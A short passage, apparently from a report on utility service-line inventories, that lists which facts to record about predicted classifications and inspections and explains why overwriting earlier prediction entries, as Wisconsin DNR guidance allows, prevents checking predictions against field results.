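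| Date of the score | Whether the model made its prediction before anyone looked |
| Basis of classification | Whether an entry came from a model, an old record or a physical inspection |
| Decision taken | Whether crews followed the list, and which sites they skipped |
| Inspection result | Whether the prediction was right |

Inspection results should include visits where the inspector could not get in, since leaving them out would hide the access problem. A building record also needs the code section that the inspector applied, because two cities may classify the same house differently.

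Utilities should add new facts to this record without deleting the old ones. Wisconsin DNR tells utilities to change a line's basis from "Statistical Analysis" to "Field Inspection Only" once a crew has seen it. That keeps the inventory up to date, but unless the utility saves the earlier entry, it erases the prediction before anyone can check it against what the crew found.
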